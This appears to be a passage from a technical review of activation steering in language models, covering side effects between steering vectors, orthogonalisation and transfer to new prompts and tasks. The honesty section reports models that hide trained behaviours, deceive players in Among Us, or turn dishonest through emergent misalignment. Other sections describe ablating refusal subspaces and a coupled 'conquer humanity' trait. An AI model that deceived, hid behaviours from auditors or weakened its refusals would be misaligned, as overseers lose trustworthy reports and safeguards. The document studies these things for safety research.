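where g₂ is the gradient of behaviour 2, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that behaviour fastest. The steering vector for behaviour 2, u₂, usually comes from an average over texts and need not point the same way as g₂. Suppose u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and g₂ = (0.5, 1). Adding u₁ then raises behaviour 2 by 0.5, half as much as adding u₂ does. The vector (1, −0.5) would avoid this side effect, but it isn't perpendicular to u₂. The gradient also varies between activations, so a vector without side effects on one prompt may have them on another.

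### Personality vectors that combine well

Some of the best evidence that near-orthogonal vectors give separate control comes from work on personality. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means vector for each end of each Big Five dimension (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They describe these vectors as approximately orthogonal, except that opposite ends of the same dimension point in roughly opposite directions.

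Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness on a questionnaire that the researchers rewrote as scenarios. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Feng and colleagues also steered several traits at once and concluded that the traits are causally independent.

Some vectors for different dimensions overlap. For example, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a positive cosine, perhaps because texts often link anxiety with inattention. Feng and colleagues report that the side effects of such overlaps are predictable and do not stop the vector arithmetic from working. An operator can therefore plan for them, but cannot control each dimension fully independently.

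Some side effects would also be hard to detect in this model. Before any steering, it scored 90.8 for compassion, 93.5 for dependability and 96.1 for calm on a scale from 0 to 100, so these scores had little room to rise if a vector for another trait also affected them. Even at its highest strength, the self-interest vector raised the self-interest score only from 7.7 to 20.8.

Other personality studies had less encouraging results. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) hypothesizes that traits are not naturally orthogonal, and reports that plain addition damages the text before it shifts personality much. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes nearly orthogonal trait directions, but their effect depended strongly on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode them.

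### Side effects between categories of refusal and sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues measured how well geometry predicts side effects by ablating the subspace for one category of a behaviour and recording what happened to the others. The main tests cover five categories of request that models refuse, such as copyright violations and deception, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Further tests on the three smallest models cover refusal categories from existing datasets and sycophancy about five kinds of claim.

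The prompts ask the model to begin its answer with one of two words, and the outcome is a decision margin:

margin = ln P(REFUSE) − ln P(COMPLY)

A change of 1 in the margin multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.7, and a change of 4 multiplies them by about 55. The sycophancy tests use a corresponding pair of labels.

Two categories could look alike merely because both involve the choice between refusing and complying. Sharma and colleagues therefore remove this shared component before they measure overlap:

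1. Compute the differences for all contrastive pairs, centre them and apply SVD.
2. Find the two components that correlate most strongly with the decision margin. These span the decision subspace.
3. Remove the decision subspace from the differences, apply PCA to what remains in each category, and keep two directions per category.

However, the main ablations use the subspaces from before this removal, so the overlap scores don't describe the subspaces that were ablated. Those subspaces can still contain part of the decision, and that part may cause some of the side effects.

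The table shows average results for refusal in the three smaller models. The effects are absolute changes in the margin.

| Model | Overlap between categories | Effect on the ablated category | Average effect on the others | Effect of ablating a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

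Ablating a category's subspace affected the other categories 91–96% as much as the category itself. The effect on the ablated category was 147 to 319 times that of ablating a random two-dimensional subspace, so removing just any two dimensions does not produce this result. But a random subspace is a weak control, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions it contains on average only about 1/2,000 of an activation's squared length. A stricter control would remove two directions that are unrelated to the behaviour but along which activations are as large as they are in the category's subspace.

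The sycophancy results show how broad the side effects are. Each cell in the next table gives the range of changes in sycophancy across all five kinds of claim after ablating the subspace for one of them. Negative numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Subspace ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | +1.01 to +2.31 | −4.43 to −2.40 | −7.03 to −3.09 |
| History | −3.06 to −1.69 | −4.70 to −2.73 | −3.02 to −1.61 |
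| Mathematics | −3.84 to −2.27 | −7.28 to −5.66 | −9.66 to −5.53 |
| Science | −0.20 to +1.72 | −6.83 to −5.27 | −7.09 to −3.99 |
| Opinions | −8.28 to −7.13 | −1.88 to −1.10 | −9.80 to −6.45 |

In almost every row, all five kinds of claim move the same way by similar amounts. Ablating the geography subspace even made Gemma more sycophantic about geography. Centring may be partly responsible, since it can hide the main direction, which runs from less to more sycophancy.

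The side effects are also asymmetric. In Llama, ablating the mathematics subspace changed the margin for opinions by −5.66, while ablating the opinions subspace changed the margin for mathematics by only −1.36. In Gemma, the asymmetry was reversed, with changes of −2.27 and −7.41. The asymmetries were even larger between refusal categories. For one pair in Gemma, the effect was 6.71 one way and 0.21 the other.

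Overlap is symmetric, so it cannot explain this. It also only weakly predicts the size of a side effect. In Gemma, the mathematics and science subspaces overlap by 0.84, yet of the two, only ablating mathematics reduced sycophancy on every kind of claim. For refusal categories, the correlation between overlap and effect size was 0.43 in Llama 3 8B, 0.21 in Mistral 7B and 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B, so overlap accounts for at most 18% of the variation in these models. The correlation was 0.35 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.21 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The larger Mistral showed a different pattern.

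Sharma and colleagues propose that the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace also matters. In their main analysis, strong side effects occurred mostly where overlap was high and this angle was small. The sycophancy results in Llama fit this pattern, since opinions have the largest angle (32°, against 8–17° for the others) and the weakest effects. The Gemma results fit less well, since the opinions and geography subspaces lie at similar angles to the decision subspace (44° and 47°), but ablating opinions had several times the effect of ablating geography. In several of the larger models, wider angles went with stronger side effects, the opposite of the main finding, so the angle is a plausible factor but does not yet reliably predict side effects.

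The overlap scores are also noisy. When the researchers re-estimated the refusal subspaces from resampled data, estimates for the same category overlapped by 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, 0.40 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral 7B, while estimates for different categories overlapped by 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31. In Mistral, two estimates for the same category were barely more alike than estimates for two different categories.

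Larger subspaces were less selective. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating one dimension changed the margin by 2.1 for the ablated category and 1.2 for the others. With two dimensions, the changes were 4.3 and 3.8. Adding a third raised the change for the other categories to 5.1 but left the change for the ablated category almost the same, at 4.2.

In another test, which resembles orthogonalisation, Sharma and colleagues ablated only the part of one refusal subspace that it does not share with another. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed the target category's margin by 1.14 and another category's by up to 1.19, compared with 3.26 and 3.33 for the full subspace. Leaving the shared part out of the ablation reduced the intended effect and the side effect by about the same proportion, so the edit became weaker but no more selective.

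All these figures are based on the probabilities of two labels, not on free text. They do not measure how often the model would refuse or give in, or whether its answers would stay coherent. Each test also compares categories within a single behaviour, either refusal or sycophancy, so the study does not show whether editing refusal changes sycophancy.

### Taking one direction out of another's vector

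In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested orthogonalisation in free text, using behaviours they had deliberately linked. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictional character with two unrelated traits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the model showed little or no sign of either behaviour.

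The researchers then added a steering vector for only one of the two behaviours, and the other appeared as well. Steering a model that had not seen the documents did not produce the untargeted behaviour. To test whether the untargeted behaviour appeared simply because the two vectors overlapped, they removed that behaviour's direction from the steering vector.

The table shows the highest rate that the untargeted behaviour reached at any combination of layer and strength.

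| Steered behaviour | Untargeted behaviour | Original vector | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The steered behaviour still reached 100% in all three cases, so the removal did not stop the vector from working. Overlap between the extracted directions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A steering vector may lead the model to imitate the character, and later layers may then add the character's other traits.

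These results are worst cases, because the untargeted behaviour appeared only within limited ranges of layer and strength, and an operator might find a setting that avoids it. The differences between the two columns of rates also mean little, because with ten test questions, one answer changes a rate by ten percentage points. A stricter test would ablate the untargeted direction from the activations at later layers too, since those layers can recreate it after the edit. The researchers also linked the behaviours artificially, using 1,000 generated documents per character, so these behaviours may be connected differently from ones such as warmth and sycophancy.

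Orthogonalisation can also weaken the intended effect. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that their vectors for the Big Five traits were far from orthogonal, with cosines of 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. They report that making all five vectors strictly orthogonal reduced the overlap but substantially weakened steering, though they give no figures for the drop. They settled on orthogonalising only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

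Their explanation is that traits share meaning the model needs to respond coherently. The published cosines make this plausible, because they imply that removing everything the openness vector shares with the other four would leave a vector whose cosine with the original is only 0.65. Scaling that vector back to full length would not restore the original direction.

The subspace's low dimension may add to the problem. Three principal components explain 93–96% of the variance among the five trait vectors in the four models with reported figures. Five non-zero vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other in three dimensions, so making them strictly orthogonal would push some of them into directions that explain little of the variance.

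The difference from PERSONA may come partly from the examples. Feng and colleagues had the model answer the same questions under opposing system prompts, while Bhandari and colleagues used a dataset of texts with high and low trait labels. If texts in such a dataset that show extraversion also tend to show openness, the vectors for the two traits will overlap. Ogasawara and colleagues' change of coordinates only partly separated sycophancy from warmth. They suspect a similar problem in their training examples, few of which lie where activations are warm but not sycophantic.

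### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Reducing sycophancy should not make a model ignore good arguments. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure both unsupported yielding, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence.

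Before any intervention, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters yielded in 17–74% of cases and updated in 54–64%, averaged over four question sets. Presenting the same evidence as the user's own claim lowered the updating rates to 40–56%.

Training a model to resist pressure often made it less responsive to evidence. In the clearest example, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B reduced yielding to pressure on a fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points, but it also reduced updating on evidence by 53.7 points, or 48.9 when the evidence came from the user. Training on both goals together reduced the conflict but didn't remove it.

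Ma and colleagues then computed a direction for each behaviour by taking the average activation after the user's pressure, or after the evidence, and subtracting the average activation with no follow-up message. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. They take this as evidence that yielding and updating share internal mechanisms. But both directions were computed by subtracting activations from conversations with no follow-up message, so some of the similarity may reflect the extra message itself.

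The test of orthogonalised steering used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved for both presentations of the evidence. Orthogonalising the directions increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The table gives the best setting for each model, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Selective settings, before → after | Best setting | Yielding | Updating, neutral note | Updating, user's claim |
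|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 → 1 | Attention heads, orthogonalised | −9.4 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 → 3 | Residual stream, orthogonalised | −4.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 → 5 | Attention heads, not orthogonalised | −10.3 | +6.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 → 1 | Feed-forward neurons, orthogonalised | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

These results are weak evidence that orthogonalising helps. The largest improvement came without it, and the test set has only about 120 questions. A gain of 1.3 points is a net change of one question, so several settings may have counted as selective by chance.

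The method of orthogonalisation may also limit the benefit. Ma and colleagues remove each direction from the other. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, this gives

y′ = y − cu and u′ = u − cy

The new vector y′ is perpendicular to the original u, and u′ is perpendicular to the original y. But y′ and u′ are not perpendicular to each other, because their cosine is −c. Steering against yielding and towards updating at equal strength then moves the activation along

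u′ − y′ = (1 + c)(u − y)

which is the same direction as before, only longer. If the researchers combined the vectors in this way, orthogonalisation could not have made joint steering in the residual stream more selective. The results for Llama 3.1 fit this: joint steering of the residual stream gave identical scores with and without orthogonalisation, and so did joint steering of the attention heads.

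### When less sycophancy means less agreement with facts

If a test presents only false or one-sided claims, a model that has become less sycophantic can look the same as one that disagrees more in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) therefore gave Llama 3 8B both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". A model with a stable view would agree with only one side, so a model that agrees with both is following the user.

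The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing answers minus the average before agreeing ones. On topics where the model had endorsed both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% in the comparison with sycophantic topics and by 20% in the comparison by category. The vector therefore reduces agreement in general, but reduces sycophantic agreement far more.

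The side effect on facts depended on the prompt. The main tests used a prompt asking the model to answer like a friend in a casual conversation. With a weaker edit, agreement with facts fell from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt, but by only 3% under the casual one. The neutral prompt produced almost no sycophancy before steering, with the model agreeing with only 5% of the same claims, so steering there would bring little benefit and considerably reduce agreement with facts.

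Buchan also compared the subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement. They overlapped only about half as much as subspaces from random splits of the same data (0.15 against 0.32), so the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. But the steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces, just as the vector (1, 1) projects equally onto two perpendicular axes. Near-orthogonal subspaces therefore do not keep the behaviours separate if the steering vector has a component in each.

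Equal projections also do not explain why the effects differ in size. Buchan suggests that later processing protects factual answers, or that individual attention heads carry a distinction that the residual stream obscures. Buchan did not test orthogonalisation directly by removing the factual subspace from the vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues had more success with separate vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement, whereas Buchan's vector pools all kinds of agreement. Buchan's main results come from one model, and the same method hardly worked in Mistral 7B, where sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%.

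### Side effects on behaviours nobody targeted

Orthogonalisation can address only the behaviours that researchers think to include. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects more widely, with 17 datasets covering harmfulness, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods, each based on single directions, and summarised the side effects as

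entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without steering)²)

The average covers every dataset that the steering did not target. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so changes of 0, 0, 0 and 20 points give an entanglement of 10, although their simple average is 5. The measure also counts improvements as side effects.

Social behaviours, including sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, showed some of the largest side effects, with declines of up to 76%. Moral and political judgement also changed considerably. Reasoning was stable, with an average entanglement below 2%. Testing only for lost reasoning ability would therefore miss most of these side effects.

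The values in the table are the gain in the target behaviour divided by entanglement. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the side effects were larger than the gain, and a negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse. Each cell lists the ratios for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order.

| Method | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a difference of means | −0.66 / 0.31 / 0.49 | 5.22 / 5.46 / 6.76 |
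| The same with an added constant shift | −0.96 / 0.32 / 1.16 | 2.00 / 4.08 / 2.09 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.04 / 0.77 / 0.23 | −0.41 / 4.14 / −0.05 |
| Adding a PCA direction | −0.79 / 1.71 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 2.12 / 5.18 |
| Zou and colleagues' method, over several layers | −0.31 / 0.19 / 0.89 | 7.05 / 1.40 / 8.70 |

Steering against bias usually produced more gain than disturbance, although the gains were below 20%. For steering against hallucination, the ratio of gain to disturbance was above 1 in only two of 15 cases. This ratio can be high even when both the gain and the disturbance are small, so it does not show whether a method is strong enough to be useful.

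Steering only under certain conditions did not reliably prevent side effects. In Llama, conditional steering against answers that contradict the supplied text also weakened refusals of harmful requests and made the model more biased. Steering against the same kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so each model would need its own correction for this side effect.

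## Does steering still work on new prompts, tasks and combinations?

Most of the tests described so far use prompts much like the examples used to build the steering vectors. An operator may also want steering to work with new wording, in free text rather than a choice between given answers, on new tasks, with new combinations of behaviours, or on a different model. A method can succeed in one of these cases and fail in another. Most of the evidence on all five concerns a single direction, and little of it concerns a true subspace.

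### New prompts

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours from multiple-choice questions and applied them to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured the effect by plotting the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers against the steering strength and taking the slope. The effect varied widely, even among questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, adding the vector made the intended answer less likely on nearly half of the inputs.

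The answer format explains part of this. The researchers had balanced the data so that A and B (or Yes and No) were the intended answer equally often, but the models were still easier to steer towards one of them, and which one depended on the behaviour. Suppose steering widens the score gap by 3 when the intended answer is B and narrows it by 1 when the intended answer is A. The average effect is +1, which looks like success even though half of the inputs move the wrong way. Balancing the examples keeps the letter itself out of the steering vector but does not make the model respond equally to the vector in both cases.

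Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Behaviours that were steerable under the original prompt mostly stayed steerable, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred best between prompts that already produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model. This is a problem for operators, who usually steer a model because it doesn't behave as they want.

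*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause, using 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The researchers built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself, and tested them all on questions in the same format. Vectors from all seven types moved the average in the intended direction, and no type was clearly best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends these experiments, reports that 29% to 43% of test inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

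A shortage of examples is not the explanation. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 contrastive pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Two properties of the training examples did predict how reliably a behaviour could be steered. One is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector v and the difference Δᵢ for each pair:

agreement = (1/n) · [cos(Δ₁, v) + cos(Δ₂, v) + … + cos(Δₙ, v)]

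The differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1) from the earlier example have a mean of (3, 0) and an agreement of 0.95, while the differences (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3) have a mean of (1, 0) and an agreement of 0.32. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that steering moved the wrong way.

The other predictor is the discriminability index, d′. It measures how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector:

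d′ = (distance between the two groups' means) / (typical spread within a group)

If both groups follow a bell curve, a d′ of 2 leaves about 16% of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a d′ of 5 leaves about 0.6%.

Agreement among the pairs' differences predicts which behaviours can be steered well, but raising it does not necessarily make steering more reliable. Adding an instruction or worked examples to the prompts raised agreement, but the resulting vectors steered no better. The instruction may have affected all the pairs in the same way, making their differences similar whatever the behaviour.

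Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction does not represent the behaviour well. Adding a second direction would not necessarily fix this. In the low-agreement example, the pairs differ in opposite ways along the second axis, so steering by a fixed amount along it would help half the inputs and harm the rest. Extra directions would help only if the steering method chose their strengths separately for each input.

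In the comparison of prompt types, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Their average effects rose and fell together across behaviours, but their effects on individual inputs matched much less well, and some were negatively correlated. This also suggests that a subspace spanned by several of these vectors might steer the model on inputs where any one of them fails. The experiments added only one vector at a time, so they do not test this.

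### From multiple choice to free text

Steering in free text has to last through a whole reply without making it incoherent, whereas a multiple-choice answer is only one token. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked whether findings from multiple choice hold in free text. They steered five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each steering vector was again a single difference of means.

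They first used d′ to choose a layer. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 test runs for each behaviour. Computing d′ requires only the activations used to build the steering vector, so an operator can rank the layers by d′ and test only the top one (5 runs) or top three (15 runs). The table shows the median share of the full search's improvement that each shortcut recovered across models and behaviours.

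| Test and source of the vector | Layer with the highest d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The method for choosing a layer therefore carries over, as long as the vector does not come from the last token of the reply. The test sets had only 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts per behaviour, so the medians are more reliable than the results for any one behaviour.

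Hundia and colleagues could predict whether steering succeeded on individual examples for some behaviours in multiple choice, but this did not carry over reliably to free text. They projected the activation for each steered answer onto the steering vector and checked whether it lay on the same side as examples with the behaviour. They scored how well this predicted success with a correlation, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. On multiple choice, the correlation was 0.92 to 1.00 for three behaviours with high d′, but only −0.07 to 0.30 for sycophancy and survival instinct, which had low d′. In free text, the results varied inconsistently across behaviours, models and ways of building the vector.

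Because the researchers built new vectors from free text, these experiments test whether the diagnostics carry over, not whether the original vectors do. The researchers note that Panickssery and colleagues found limited transfer when they applied vectors built from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers. With the new vectors, free-text steering often worked well. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering at the best layer raised the average sycophancy score from between 0.35 and 0.41 to 0.89 in all three models.

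Whether a behaviour seems steerable can depend on which tokens the vector is taken from. For survival instinct in Qwen3.5 9B, a vector averaged over the reply raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45 at its best layer, while a vector from the last token of the prompt raised it from 0.41 to 0.99. A single direction was therefore enough, but someone who had tried only the first vector might have concluded that the behaviour needs more dimensions.

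Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, report weaker results for free text. They generated 1.4 million steered answers in three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently. Success rates were 16% to 22% for difference-of-means directions and 11% to 23% for probe directions.

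These rates average over every strength tested, including strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so an operator who tunes the strength for each concept should do better. No single strength worked well for all concepts, because the useful range differed greatly between concepts, though less between prompts. Formatting concepts, such as using emojis or capital letters, were the hardest, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for concepts about content type or persona.

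Fan and colleagues could partly predict the outcome from the first six tokens. They ran each opening through the model with and without steering, compared the activations at several layers, and trained a classifier to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

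So there seems to be useful information about whether steering succeeds that a single projection onto the steering vector often misses. But some of the classifier's accuracy may come from detecting how strong the edit is, since weak and strong edits fail in different ways.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a way to predict how steerable a concept is without any training. The method passes the steering vector through the model's output step and checks whether the vector favours the intended token. Across five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steerability. Hundia and colleagues point out that the method requires a single known target token, which sycophancy and most free-text behaviours lack.

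### New tasks

Some steering vectors transfer easily between tasks. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested vectors that represent the language of a text in Qwen2.5 7B, with one direction per language. Vectors built from maths problems worked without loss on a logical inference test, and vice versa. This is a relatively easy case because the language stays the same whatever the task.

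Honesty is a harder test, because a model can have many reasons to deceive. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) extracted one honesty direction from 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt describes a mistake the model made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the average activation over each reply, and took from it the steering direction v and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations.

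Ordinary additive steering pushes every token, including those that are already on the honest side. Herbster and colleagues therefore propose two methods that edit a token only if v·h < m. The first moves it to a fixed target s, with the same edit as parameterised steering. The second reflects it across the boundary, with a strength α:

h′ = h + 2α(m − v·h)v

For example, let m = 0, s = 3 and α = 1. A token at −2 moves to 3 with the fixed target and to 2 with the reflection. A token at −0.1 also moves to 3 with the fixed target, but only to 0.1 with the reflection. The fixed-target method resembles the activation capping of Lu and colleagues, except that capping uses the same value for the target and the boundary.

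They used much stronger settings than those in this example. In Llama 3.3 70B, the reflection used α = 4, which moved a token from 1 below the boundary to 7 above it. The fixed target was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. That standard deviation measures the spread of averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, but the edit still pushes tokens well beyond the typical honest reply.

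On new scenarios of the same kind, Llama scored 93 out of 100 for honesty with the honest prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. Under the dishonest prompt, steering raised the score to 77 with the fixed target, 62 with the reflection and 75 with ordinary addition.

The researchers then used the same direction in four new settings. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. In the game Among Us, impostors win by deceiving the other players, called crewmates, and the researchers steered only the impostors. In AuditBench, an investigator model tries to uncover a behaviour that another model was trained to hide. In the last setting, fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice had made it misbehave in other areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

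| Setting and measure | No steering | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, games that the crewmates won | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% (both methods) | 83–91% (both methods) |
| Emergent misalignment, honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

On MASK, ordinary addition reached 77.1%, between the scores of the two selective methods, so the transfer seems to come from the direction itself, with the boundary mainly protecting other abilities. In Qwen3.6 27B, using that model's own direction, all three methods raised the MASK score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

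The 95% win rate with fixed-target steering in Among Us may be partly due to weaker play by the impostors. This steering lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 82.2% to 65.8%, because many neutral tokens fell below the honesty boundary and were moved all the way to the target. The reflection moves such tokens much less, and accuracy stayed at 78.9%. Its 80% win rate is therefore better evidence that honesty changed the outcome. In Qwen, fixed-target steering lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point.

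The AuditBench result combines a new steering method with a new set of training examples. With the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, the investigator found only 35% to 39% of the hidden behaviours, fewer than without steering. Herbster and colleagues credit both changes for their improvement, but the test does not measure their effects separately.

In the model with emergent misalignment, steering restored honesty more fully than good behaviour in general. The MASK score rose above 56.3%, the model's score before the harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers, which was zero before the fine-tuning, fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with the fixed target and to 20.8% with the reflection. Correcting the remaining misaligned answers might require more directions.

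Long conversations also differ from the single replies that most studies test. In Llama, all three honesty methods kept working over five turns of questioning, but ordinary addition led to the most repetition and the reflection to the least. When the researchers steered towards compassion with a separate vector, coherence declined over ten turns under ordinary addition but held steady under the selective methods.

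### What the honesty result implies for subspaces

One direction improved honesty whether the deception came from an instruction, an incentive or fine-tuning. Any honesty subspace would have to beat this demanding baseline in the same settings, with the same loss of other abilities. Herbster and colleagues attribute the weak results of some earlier honesty steering to poor training examples and poor layer choice. When one direction fails, it therefore makes sense to improve the examples and layer choice before adding dimensions.

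The result does not establish that honesty has only one direction, because a single direction can be enough for control even when the model represents more, as with safety refusals. All four settings also resemble the training scenarios in that the model hides or contradicts information it has. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth were near chance on sycophantic lies. Sycophancy, which Herbster and colleagues leave to future work, is one place where a second direction might be useful.

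The original task also leaves room for improvement, since the best method reached 77 and the honest prompt reached 93. A second direction might close part of this gap, but so might steering at several layers.

Extending the boundary rule to several directions would bring back interference. Suppose two behaviours have the directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), both with a boundary at 0, and the activation is (−1, 0.2). Its projections are −1 and 0.76, so only the first behaviour needs correcting. Reflecting the activation across the first boundary gives (1, 0.2), but this changes the projection on u₂ to −0.44, which is on the wrong side of the second boundary. A rule for several directions would need to solve for all the projections together, like the joint calculation of strengths described earlier.

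*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a counterexample, in which a single steering vector generalised substantially worse than fine-tuning. The paper studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits or abilities from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. A vector optimised to reproduce such an ability did about as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar inputs. On inputs between the whole numbers used in training, however, the share of variation that the vector's answers explained (R²) fell from 0.39 to 0.11. The paper compares the vector with fine-tuning, so it does not show whether steering with several directions, or at several layers, would have closed the gap.

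Evidence on true subspaces is limited and mixed. Wang and colleagues found that subspaces of up to five dimensions, built from safety refusals, did not carry over to refusals in general contexts. Sharma and colleagues found that ablating a two-dimensional subspace for one category of refusal changed other categories almost as much. This side effect shows poor selectivity, but it can be read as good transfer if an operator wants to change all the categories together. The tests did not cover free text.

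### Unseen combinations

Researchers can also test a method on combinations of behaviours that were absent from its training. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, using extra input tokens instead of edits to activations. The result shows what a method can gain by learning how to combine behaviours, although it does not involve a steering vector or a steering subspace.

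Each behaviour has its own trained token, which comes after the prompt and has the same effect as a written instruction. To train it, the researchers run the same frozen model twice, once with the instruction and once with the token, and adjust the token until the model's predictions match. They then freeze these tokens and train an "and" token to go between them, using only pairs of behaviours.

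The study covers 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words or writing in capitals. The "and" token was trained on 11 of them, leaving out German, title case, a length of 70 to 90 words, and exactly three sentences. A combination counts as unseen if it includes at least one of these four. Training included no sets of three behaviours, so even the "seen" sets of three are new combinations of behaviours used in training. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3 8B's answers that met every requirement.

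| Method | Two, seen | Two, unseen | Three, seen | Three, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged fine-tuned weights | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Tokens with "and" plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

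The unseen behaviours are harder than the seen ones, so the drop in accuracy from seen to unseen combinations does not by itself measure generalisation. German and title case, for example, have conflicting rules about capital letters. Written instructions involve no training on the seen combinations, yet their accuracy on pairs also falls, by 18.9 points. Accuracy for the trained tokens falls by 14.0 points, so the tokens handle the new behaviours somewhat better than instructions do.

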